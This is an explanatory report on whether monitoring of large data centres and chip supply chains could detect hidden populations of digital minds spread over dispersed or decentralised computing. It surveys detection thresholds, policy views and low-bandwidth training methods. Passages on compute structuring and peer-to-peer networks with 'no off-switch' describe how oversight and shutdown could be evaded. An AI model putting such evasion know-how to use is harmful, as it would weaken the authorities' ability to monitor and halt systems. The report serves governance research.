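# Dispersed computing and the detection of hidden digital populations

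## What monitoring of large facilities detects, and what a digital population is

Dispersed computing is computing spread over many separate places, such as server rooms, offices and homes, instead of one large facility. It matters to the debate about digital minds, which are computer systems that have, or may have, experiences or interests that matter morally. Several philosophers want humanity to hold off from creating such minds in large numbers, at least for now, and enforcing a rule like that would require a way to find violators. Plans for policing AI have so far relied on the size of the computers, since a data centre that draws as much electricity as a city's homes is hard to miss. Researchers know much less about whether a monitor could find the same computing power spread over a thousand small sites. Nearly all of what they do know concerns the training of AI models, so applying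 it to populations of digital minds requires inference, sometimes well beyond the evidence.

### Digital minds and digital populations

Definitions of a digital mind differ. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, three philosophers writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, define one as a conscious individual whose mental states come from an inorganic computer instead of a brain. By "conscious" they mean what philosophers call phenomenally conscious: it feels like something to be that individual, as it does to have a pain in the foot and does not in dreamless sleep. They don't make consciousness a condition of moral standing, because some philosophers think that certain kinds of unconscious agency might be enough. The broader definition above allows for that view and also includes systems that only might have experiences, which is the case a regulator would face. Some theories of consciousness rule out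 digital minds. Mogensen and colleagues disagree among themselves about those theories, but all think the philosophy is too unsettled to dismiss the possibility.

A digital population is many digital minds running at the same time, whether or not they interact. Because a digital mind is software, making another requires only copying it and finding a machine to run the copy. The population could therefore grow very fast until hardware, energy or money ran short. Counting its members may be difficult, because a single model that holds a million conversations at once might be one mind, a million minds or none.

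The few forecasts of when this might happen are speculative. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked about computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity to be benefited or harmed at least roughly as great as a typical human's. The median respondent put the probability that someone will have created such a system at 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

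The median respondent expected the welfare capacity of all digital minds together to match that of a million humans two years after the first one appeared, and that of a billion humans after five years. Because these figures measure capacity for welfare, a smaller number of unusually sensitive minds could also reach them. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and digital minds are probably fairly easy to make in a world where that is true. Answers also varied widely. Excluding people who answered "never", the mean wait for the billion mark was 89 years.

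Caviola and Saad warn that recruiting through digital minds groups and AI policy networks probably favoured people who take the subject seriously. This bias may have had little effect on the timing estimate, since the median year for even odds was also 2050 in a larger survey of AI researchers and the American public by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues. The growth figures have no comparable support.

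One reason respondents gave for expecting fast growth was that training the first digital mind would probably take far more computing than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same machines to run copies, perhaps thousands or millions of them. Respondents also expected companies in a few powerful countries to create most digital minds. If they are right, the first large population would be in large data centres by default, and dispersal would become attractive mainly after a rule had put those data centres off limits.

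### Why some writers want to wait

Bradford Saad, co-author of the survey, argues for such a rule in a series of essays. His *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes governance that prevents the creation of digital minds, governance that protects them from mistreatment, and governance that integrates them into society. He favours prevention for the near term, and points out in *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* that this need not mean a ban.

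*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* gives several reasons for preventing the creation of digital minds. People today show little moral concern for digital minds, which suggests that creating them on a large scale would lead to large-scale mistreatment. Even people who wanted to treat them well would not know how. Protecting digital minds would require more complex institutions than preventing them, and measures that keep powerful AI under control might wrong an AI that has interests. Because all of these reasons could cease to apply, Saad wants prevention to be provisional, with exit conditions agreed in advance, such as suitably low risks of mass digital suffering, reliable ways of measuring a system's welfare, or institutions able to defend its basic interests. Someone who thinks it is wrong to create any new beings could insist on a permanent rule, but Saad argues that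 even this person has a practical reason to accept a provisional one, because the alternative on offer is no rule.

The long reflection, an older idea from the same circle of writers, has similar implications. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill use the term for a period in which humanity, having reduced the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, puts off major irreversible choices while it works out what is of value. In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020), reprinted in the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord describes humanity as "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the period should last, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years, which MacAskill once floated.

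Filling the world with digital minds is plausibly a choice to postpone. A government could stop making new ones, but it could hardly delete the existing ones if they have interests, so Saad describes a reversal as a halt to further creation with "legacy protections" for those that already exist. One of his possible exit conditions is endorsement by some civilisation-wide deliberation, though the deliberation might itself need a few digital minds as evidence or participants.

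Saad's prevention proposal would apply now, while the long reflection would begin only after the great dangers have passed. Both would need a restraint regime, meaning rules and enforcement that hold back the creation of digital minds for a period that might be ten years or a thousand. Over the longer spans, chips would improve, and so would the means of hiding digital minds.

### Training, running and the units of computing

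AI companies use computing in two ways. Training produces a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers using large amounts of data. Running, or inference, uses the finished model. A restraint regime might cover both, but a population of digital minds is primarily something that runs.

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, as kilometres measure a journey, while operations per second measure the speed of a machine. Since chips differ, analysts convert speeds into H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip by Nvidia that does about 10^15 operations a second when each number takes up 16 bits. (At 8 bits it does twice as many, a detail that matters below.)

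Links between machines differ in bandwidth, which is how much data a link carries per second, and latency, which is how long a message takes to arrive. Data centres have far more bandwidth than homes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts standard data-centre connections at 400 gigabits a second or more, and the average American household connection at 310 megabits a second for downloads and 57 for uploads. The data-centre connection is therefore about 7,000 times faster than the household upload. Large training runs have traditionally needed fast links because their many chips must keep comparing and merging their results.

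Methods that loosen this requirement have produced two arrangements that policy discussions tend to confuse. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling training *distributed* when one organisation coordinates it across physically distant sites, and *decentralised* when a community contributes the computers and no central body coordinates them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained across several data centres, is an example of the first. INTELLECT-1, a smaller model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet on chips from many contributors, falls under the second, although the paper notes that no project had yet become fully decentralised. An enforcer can write to or fine the company behind a distributed run, whose sites may each be enormous, as OpenAI's were, but a fully decentralised run may have nobody in particular behind it. Both count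 as dispersed computing, and each self-contained computer or small cluster in such a network is a node.

### How a large facility gives itself away

Facility-based detection means finding computing by the power use, heat, size and construction of the buildings that house it. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. Rahman states that nobody can hide a data centre of this class, given its electricity consumption and physical footprint.

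Electricity use is the most direct sign of a large computing site. Offices and shops use much more power by day than by night, whereas a computing site draws a high, steady load at all hours, and a utility's records show the difference. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The United States alone has 137 identified crypto-mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A high, steady load therefore helps an inspector decide where to look but gives little evidence of what a site is used for.

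Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is what satellites pick out best. A site of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building itself may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In American survey data, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of those at or below that size, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) considers infrared images particularly promising for detecting concealed sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that an analyst would look for a building that stays within a narrow band of temperature all day, because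 its chips and cooling never stop.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, and that the detectable signs diminish quickly below that size. They acknowledge that their evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from one open-source project, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

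It may be possible to hide even a very large facility. Koopmanschap and Barten assume in their estimates that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying, they do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. A 100-megawatt site is conspicuous, and keeping it secret would probably take the resources of a state.

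Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can tell an AI data centre from any other data centre. No image could show whether the programs inside have experiences. Facility-based detection finds a concentration of computing, and anything about minds has to be learned by inspecting it afterwards.

### Registration thresholds

Governments can also set a registration threshold, an amount of computing above which a site's owner must declare it to a regulator. In the United States, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report large training runs and large clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to the text in DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by links of over 100 gigabits a second,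 and could in theory do 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or half as many chips if one counts 8-bit arithmetic. DatacenterDynamics remarked at the time that the order left the precision unclear.

The rule's restriction to a single data centre would have mattered a great deal for dispersed computing, because an owner of 100,000 chips had to report the cluster if it was in one building but not if the chips were divided between two towns. A separate rule required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP wherever it took place, but it did not cover how many copies of the model ran afterwards.

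The strictest proposal sets a far lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Rahman. Their treaty is meant to stop AI from surpassing human abilities before anyone can make it safe, and is not about digital minds. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at full speed and 16-bit precision, they would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the size above which the treaty would prohibit a training run. One site just below the limit could therefore barely break the training rule by itself, and the danger is that several sites could work together.

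The treaty would still allow people to run existing AI models. Its ban on unmonitored clusters would affect a digital population only by forcing the larger machines into places where inspectors could look. The inspectors would then need a test for which of the permitted programs are minds, and the treaty does not provide one.

Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), set thresholds between these extremes. The table converts all four thresholds to power, at Koopmanschap and Barten's rough rate of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and then to households, at the 1.25 kilowatts per household implied by Kryś and colleagues' figure.

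| Proposal | Operations a second | H100-equivalents | Power draw | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,000 | 1 MW | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 | 100 | 100 kW | 80 |
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 16 kW | 13 |

The last row is a generous estimate. Nvidia lists a maximum power of 700 watts for each H100, so 16 of them draw up to about 11 kilowatts, counting only the chips. That is as much as nine average households use, and newer chips do the same work with less power.

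Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw about 10 megawatts or more, a limit that falls between the first and second rows of the table. The American order asked owners to declare sites ten times that size, which an analyst could have found anyway. The three later proposals cover sites too small for satellites to detect reliably, the smallest of which is less than 1/600 of the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore rely heavily on other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, compulsory reporting and rewards for informants.

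## Three views of what dispersed computing does to monitoring

Plans for policing AI through its computers, known as compute governance, mostly start from an argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024). The paper argues that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large sites are conspicuous, governments can keep people from buying advanced chips, and operations can be counted. A very concentrated supply chain makes all of this easier.

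People who study compute governance disagree about how badly dispersed computing threatens detection. On what might be called the erosion view, monitoring large facilities becomes less effective as computing spreads out. On the concentration view, most computing will stay in large facilities because it is cheaper there. On the tracking view, dispersal defeats monitors who watch buildings, but those who follow chips, purchases and people remain fairly well placed. Some writers support more than one view. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 report, has defended both the concentration and tracking views, and Kryś and colleagues supply arguments for both erosion and concentration.

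All three views come from arguments about AI models, and mainly about training them. None of their holders discusses digital minds.

### The erosion view

The case in its strongest form runs as follows.

1. Monitors can find large AI projects because those projects have needed many closely linked chips in identifiable data centres.
2. Newer training methods let distant machines exchange results far less often, so a project no longer needs a single site.
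3. A developer can therefore divide a project into pieces, each below the size that monitors notice or regulators ask about.
4. If the machines belong to many contributors and nobody coordinates them, an authority that does find the project has nobody to order to stop.
5. Therefore monitoring of large facilities will lose much of its force as these methods spread, and authorities will lose the power to shut some projects down.

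Kryś and colleagues call the third step compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid a report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an example from Moon and colleagues at the research institute RAND. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which its developers could in theory have passed off as 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22 each. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies might recognise the pieces of a split job from the traffic between them, but only if the companies shared information among themselves. They don't claim to know how likely anyone is to try compute structuring.

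Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware. Most of them assume that advanced training happens in centralised data centres, an assumption he calls "increasingly fragile". If distributed training keeps scaling up, he writes, large training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. His evidence on this point comes largely from Kryś and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

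A later paper, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), gives a separate reason to think that rules on large training runs will miss things. Ansari argues that much of what a model can do now depends on how people run it. They let it reason for longer, attempt a question many times, or use tools, and they compress capable models to fit on consumer hardware. He found that the European Union's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice all set thresholds for training, but none imposes any duty on running models. He also rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, but based the ratings on large commercial providers. He treats models that people run on their own machines as a gap in coverage, and a population dispersed over home computers would fall into that gap.

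### A network without an off-switch

The fourth premise would matter even if a monitor could see everything. Some safety researchers want governments to keep the ability to shut down a powerful AI, in training and in use, in case it pursues the wrong goals or someone misuses it. Kryś and colleagues ask how dispersed computing affects that ability.

They begin with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers produced by training so that anyone can run a copy. Publication makes a shutdown harder, but they think one is still possible. Running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, which most people can't afford and which are mostly in central clusters, so an authority can go to the clusters' owners.

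Most networks of chips have a centre, either a server through which the machines combine their results or an organisation that assigns and monitors the work. In a full peer-to-peer network, the machines deal directly with one another without either of these, and there may be no central owner. A new machine can join without anyone's approval because the others check its work through cryptographic proofs. When a machine fails, the rest reorganise and carry on, and its replacement gets the information it needs from them. If police seized fifty machines, the network would lose roughly their share of its computing power and keep running. Kryś and colleagues conclude that people might train or run models with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", and that AI agents acting on their own would make the problem worse. Developers of decentralised AI call this the "no off-switch" problem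 and have no clear solution to it.

No project was fully decentralised in mid-2025, so the problem had not yet arisen. Kryś and colleagues also note that running a model over a network differs in important ways from training one, though developers are working on both.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raises the most sweeping doubt. According to Ansari, Mueller describes AI computing as "just distributed computing" in a 2025 article in *Telecommunications Policy*. Mueller argues that a government could govern it as a general capability only with total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, and he considers such control unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this "the strongest sceptical position in the literature" and discusses it among the threats from distributed training.

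Mueller's own summary of his thinking is broader than that placement suggests. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) treats AI as a label for the latest uses of an ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software, and finds no clear line between governing AI and governing the rest. On this view, rules for AI would require "systemic awareness of nearly all manifestations of computing", including controls on chips and regulation of cloud companies, software, data and the internet. He thinks current proposals tend either to be unworkable or to centralise power to an extraordinary degree. His argument does not depend on whether people can train a model across distant sites.

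He also makes a political argument that doesn't depend on detection. In June 2026 the company Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development. Mueller's institute replied in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), which reprints a passage from its earlier research. According to the passage, the United States, China and other powers would not trust one another enough to stop and would not open their computers to foreign inspectors. Even if inspectors could detect every violation, the governments that complied could not force a large state to do so. A pause that did work would mean "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communication technology] capabilities worldwide".

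Defenders of compute governance can answer the first argument by limiting their proposals to certain hardware. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?* summarises a 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues, and the first safeguard it lists from their recommendations is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing. Their proposals concern high-end AI chips in data centres, which a government can count without knowing what is on anyone's laptop.

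This answer works for anything that needs high-end chips, but it is unclear whether digital minds would need them. If a mind could run on a home computer, the exemption that answers Mueller would cover the mind as well, and closing that gap would require a restraint regime to move towards the surveillance he describes. Neither possibility affects his political argument, because a powerful state that wanted a digital population would not need to hide it.

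### The concentration view

People who expect computing to stay concentrated rely on economics more than on the limits of technology.

1. Low-communication methods change how people can combine chips. They don't reduce the amount of computing that a large model takes, and dispersal wastes some of it.
2. The companies with the most chips can afford large data centres, which are more efficient, and can quickly copy any useful method that dispersed projects invent.
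3. Volunteer networks and small firms are unlikely to gather comparable amounts of computing in the near future.
4. Therefore the largest projects will stay with a few rich owners, whom governments can identify and watch even if each uses several sites.

Kryś and colleagues argue that dispersal weakens detection, and they also insist on the first two premises. They add that very fast memory makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which shuts out poorer competitors whatever their training method. They expect chip export controls to remain useful for the foreseeable future.

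Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Jaime Sevilla, examines the third premise. He reviewed more than a hundred papers and concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible even at the scale of the largest models. He doubts that anyone will do so this decade, because large companies have better options and small ones lack the chips. The largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. Their computing was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models, so the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends held.

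Counted from December 2025, that comes to the middle of 2031, months after the end of the decade. Sevilla thinks the growth of dispersed runs might slow before then. But even on his forecast, the concentration view is safe for only a few years, so it is of little use in judging a restraint regime meant to last for decades. He also concedes that decentralised projects limit what regulation can reach if enforcement depends on large data centres.

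Heim and his fellow researcher Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own enough computing for the most advanced models, even counting all their locations together. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts, and could pool their records to catch a customer who split a job among them. On this argument, the number of sites hardly matters because the number of owners stays small.

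The article argues that anyone who secretly built many small sites would have to connect them with huge amounts of optical fibre, and that such construction is easy to see. Later work has weakened this argument. Rahman has modelled large training runs over links slower than the average American household's download speed. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable for training the most advanced models, but Sevilla, from the same institute, now thinks it is probably good enough. That leaves the article's claim that dispersal isn't worth the money, to which it allows one exception. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by having its attempts scored, machines need to exchange fewer updates, so companies might find dispersal more attractive as they do more of it. Erdil cautioned that nobody understood this well yet.

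The cost argument also depends on developers being free to choose a large data centre. Rahman estimates that dispersed training over ordinary connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. He writes that companies have no reason to pay that today, but some might if regulation restricted them. A restraint regime would be regulation of this kind.

### The tracking view

Holders of the tracking view grant the erosion view its point about buildings and dispute what follows from it.

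1. Monitors cannot pick out small sites by their heat, electricity use or appearance.
2. A dispersed project needs more chips and more money than a concentrated one with the same result, and it needs people to buy, install and maintain machines in many places.
3. Authorities can follow chips from the few factories that make them, examine large purchases, and reward insiders who come forward.
4. Each additional site gives an investigator another chance, and one discovered site can lead to the others.
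5. Therefore monitoring can survive dispersal if it follows chips, money and people.

The second step is distinctive because it treats dispersal as a weakness. Rahman points out that a small, trusted team can in principle run a training project inside one secure building, while an operation with hundreds of sites needs a large workforce, any member of which might talk. He finds today's technical countermeasures insufficient, but thinks that a chip registry combined with rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work would let AI governance continue "without loopholes". He is more cautious in his appendix, where he says that no single tool defeats a determined state. He also says there that chips now in use lack the features a regulator would need to verify their location or switch them off, and that regulators cannot retrofit many of them.

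Scher and colleagues, whose proposed treaty would register even small clusters, share the general approach. According to Rahman, they set their limit low to make training across several unregistered clusters difficult. He argues that recent methods have made the limit outdated as the treaty defines it, and he wants a second limit on the memory attached to the chips. Both sides would enforce the limits through chips and people, but they disagree about where to set them.

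Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND with Heim among its authors, go further into how states might check on one another. They divide the job in two. A verifier must confirm that a state's declared computing does what the state claims, and must also confirm that there is no undeclared computing, including hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". They propose six layers of checks:

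- security features built into the chips;
- devices that tap the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Their claim is about what states could eventually do, since engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology. The whistleblower programmes and interviews are closest to ready, but it is unclear how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie.

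This view has two limits. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activity. The chip-tracking part of the view also depends on only a few companies being able to make the most advanced chips. Ansari names TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, and notes that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them. New governance features in chips would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread. The leverage over manufacturing fades by about 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in his optimistic one.

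### What the views imply for a hidden population

Everything in this part is inference, because each view has to be carried over from AI models to minds.

The erosion view applies more directly to digital minds than to training. The case for dispersed training depends on methods that let machines merge their results less often, but minds that don't interact have nothing to merge. If one mind fits on one node, a population could spread over thousands of nodes without any advance in training methods. The off-switch problem would arise even without a sophisticated network, since each machine could carry on alone. Because Saad's legacy protections would cover the minds already running, an authority would need to prevent copying on machines it might not know about, which may be harder than switching those machines off. If a mind needs a large cluster to run, the argument by Kryś and colleagues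 about open-weight models applies, and the authority would need to find the cluster's owner.

Part of the concentration view still holds when it is applied to digital populations instead of AI training. A population can't exceed the computing available to run it, so the very largest populations would have to be in the largest data centres. But it is no longer reassuring that small operators are far behind the leaders. A company that trains its model with a thousandth of its rival's computing will probably lose customers, whereas a population a thousandth the size of the largest possible one might still number in the millions. People who hide minds out of conviction, or to mistreat them, also don't have to match a rival's costs. For a restraint regime, the view implies a ceiling on the size of hidden populations, perhaps a low one.

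The tracking view is stronger for a long-lived population than for a training run, which eventually ends. Rahman gives his imaginary evader at most about two years and notes that the risk of exposure grows with each month of operation. A population meant to last for decades would run that risk for decades. But the view is much weaker for small machines. A registry of specialised AI chips would not list a home computer's processor, and Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out small operations. If each host volunteered one machine, an investigator would have no payroll or large purchase to notice, and the hosts would probably be loyal.

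Training matters for monitoring because somebody has to produce the first mind. If that takes a large facility, a regime could focus its monitoring there, and the concentration view would be encouraging. But a finished model is a file that somebody can steal or publish. Once that happens, watching the training sites no longer helps, and the size of the hidden population depends on where copies can run.

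### Where the views part

1. Can people train large models over ordinary internet connections? Holders of the erosion and tracking views think the methods are good enough, or soon will be, to get round existing rules. Holders of the concentration view increasingly accept the methods and doubt the scale.
2. Can a population of minds run on small sites and home devices? The erosion view needs a yes if it is to apply to populations, and a yes for home devices would also weaken the best reply to Mueller.
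3. How much computing lies outside large facilities, and how many minds could it hold? The concentration view offers reassurance only if the answer is small in moral terms, whatever share of the world's computing it represents.
4. Are many small sites harder to find than one large one? Everyone agrees that they are harder to see from outside. The tracking view depends on whether chips, purchases and staff give them away.
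5. How much must a restraint regime catch, and what would catching more cost? A regime that could tolerate small hidden populations might manage with chip registries and informants. One that could tolerate none would have to watch ordinary computers.

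## Whether large models can be trained over ordinary internet connections

Training a large model over the internet is hard mainly because the machines must exchange so much data. Developers usually divide the work by data parallelism, in which every machine holds a complete copy of the model and reads its own share of a batch of text. Each machine then computes a gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower each of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to improve its predictions on that text. The machines average their gradients before any of them takes the next step, so that the copies stay identical. At every step, they must therefore exchange gradients that have one entry for every parameter.

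Epoch AI has calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its developers updated it about 235,000 times during training. At 32 bits per parameter, a gradient for this model is about 21 trillion bits long, and each machine must send one and receive one at every update. At 60 megabits a second, one exchange takes about eight days and the whole run takes about 5,000 years. If each exchange must finish within ten minutes, the largest model the machines can train has about 600 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

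Home computers also differ in speed, and their owners switch them off. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, a report from the company Pluralis Research, note that machines fail often even in a data centre. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Standard software halts every machine when one fails and restarts from a saved copy. That is tolerable every three hours, but volunteers' machines may join and leave every few minutes. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists slow machines, network delay and stability over very long runs as the main difficulties of training across sites. Epoch AI expects clever engineering to solve them and regards bandwidth as the more serious problem.

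### Exchanging updates less often and in smaller form

The simplest way to save bandwidth is to let each machine work alone for longer. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper from Google, sets out the procedure:

1. All M machines begin a round with the same parameters, θ.
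2. Each machine takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and arrives at its own parameters, θ_m. These are the local steps.
3. Each machine computes the difference θ − θ_m, which records how far it has moved.
4. The machines average their differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m).
5. They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update θ, then begin the next round from the result.

In the last step, DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from previous rounds, a technique known as momentum. Douillard and colleagues found that this gave much better models than plain averaging. The machines exchange data only once every H steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, H can be as high as 500 with only a small loss in performance. Some loss is normal because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

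Machines can also send less data in each exchange by rounding each number to fewer bits (quantisation) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). Both methods lose information, so developers add error feedback, in which each machine stores what it left out and adds it to its next update. A small change that keeps recurring therefore builds up until the machine sends it.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined all three techniques. Their software divides an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. This reduces a block from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, which is 146 times smaller.

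Updates can be compressed only so far before the model gets worse, and the limit seems to depend on the whole training method. When Google's researchers reduced DiLoCo's updates from 16 bits per number to 4, the model's error on unseen text rose by only 0.09%, but it rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit. Lidin and colleagues trained successfully with 2 bits, probably because error feedback recovered much of what the rounding lost.

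*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version of DiLoCo in which the machines divide the model into fragments and exchange them at different steps. To avoid waiting, they keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the averaged result a few steps late. Together with local steps and 4-bit numbers, this cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100, according to Epoch AI.

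The parts of such a method may not work separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a test that used the overlap without the fragments. The gain on slow links was negligible, and training diverged (broke down) after about 900 steps in one trial run and about 500 in the other. The paper concludes that the fragments are crucial to keeping training stable when results arrive late.

The savings from sending smaller updates and sending them less often multiply, at least on paper. Compressing DeepSeek-V3's update by a factor of 146 shortens each exchange from eight days to about 80 minutes. Exchanging updates only after every 100 local steps cuts the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 2,350. Together these reduce total communication time from 5,000 years to about 133 days, and the machines could keep computing during most of that time if communication and computation overlap.

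This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model would need no extra updates to make up for drift and compression. Nobody has combined the methods at this size. The calculation also assumes that each site can hold the whole model, but at 32 bits per parameter, 671 billion parameters take up 2.7 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can store.

### Splitting the model between machines

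In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few of the successive layers through which a model processes text, so no machine needs enough memory for the whole model. The first machine passes its results, called activations, to the second, and so on to the last. Gradients then travel back along the same path. Because the machines must exchange data for every small batch of text, the method seems poorly suited to slow connections.

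In 2023 Ryabinin and colleagues published SWARM, which makes pipeline training more practical by letting it run on unreliable machines. They also observed that doubling a model's width (how many numbers represent each token) doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the computing, so machines training larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

Pluralis found a way to shrink the activations. In the model that Avraham and colleagues trained, one batch of 4,096 tokens would otherwise produce about 670 million bits at each handover between machines, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. They built the model so that everything its layers add lies within a shared set of about 51 directions, instead of 5,120. A machine needs to send only the 51 coordinates, from which the next machine can reconstruct the activations exactly,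 so the handover takes about 0.03 seconds. In their smaller experiments, the restriction did not slow learning.

Several machines hold copies of the same layers. To keep the copies from drifting too far apart, the machines average a random selection of their parameters, for instance 5%, every few steps. For one block of layers, this means sending about half a billion bits instead of ten billion. The exchange runs in the background, and each machine applies the average as a correction so that it keeps the progress made in the meantime.

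Long inputs create a similar problem, because a developer may have to split one document between machines. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested training on inputs of 132,000 tokens divided among eight chips. Without compression, training over links of 300 megabits a second was more than 20 times slower than over a data-centre network, and a full run would have taken over 150 days. With compression, a model of 800 million parameters did as well as one trained on the fast network. That is a small model by current standards, so the result mainly shows that long inputs don't make training over slow links impossible.

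### What developers have trained

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) suggests that this field is more advanced than many researchers realise. It describes an early training run that volunteers finished in 22 days, which would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. Later runs have been much larger.

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 across up to 14 sites with eight H100 chips each. Each site took 100 training steps on its own between exchanges and sent its updates at 8 bits per number. The 100 steps took about 38 minutes and the exchange about eight, so the chips were busy about 82% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a conventional model trained at around the same time with a similar amount of computing. Prime Intellect approved the contributors in advance.

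Anyone with suitable equipment could join the training of Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion parameters published in March 2026. Each site was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so these were not home computers. The contributors trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 sites contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each site trained for 30 steps on its own between exchanges of updates. A program called a validator scored the updates and chose which ones to include, and a blockchain system rewarded the contributors.

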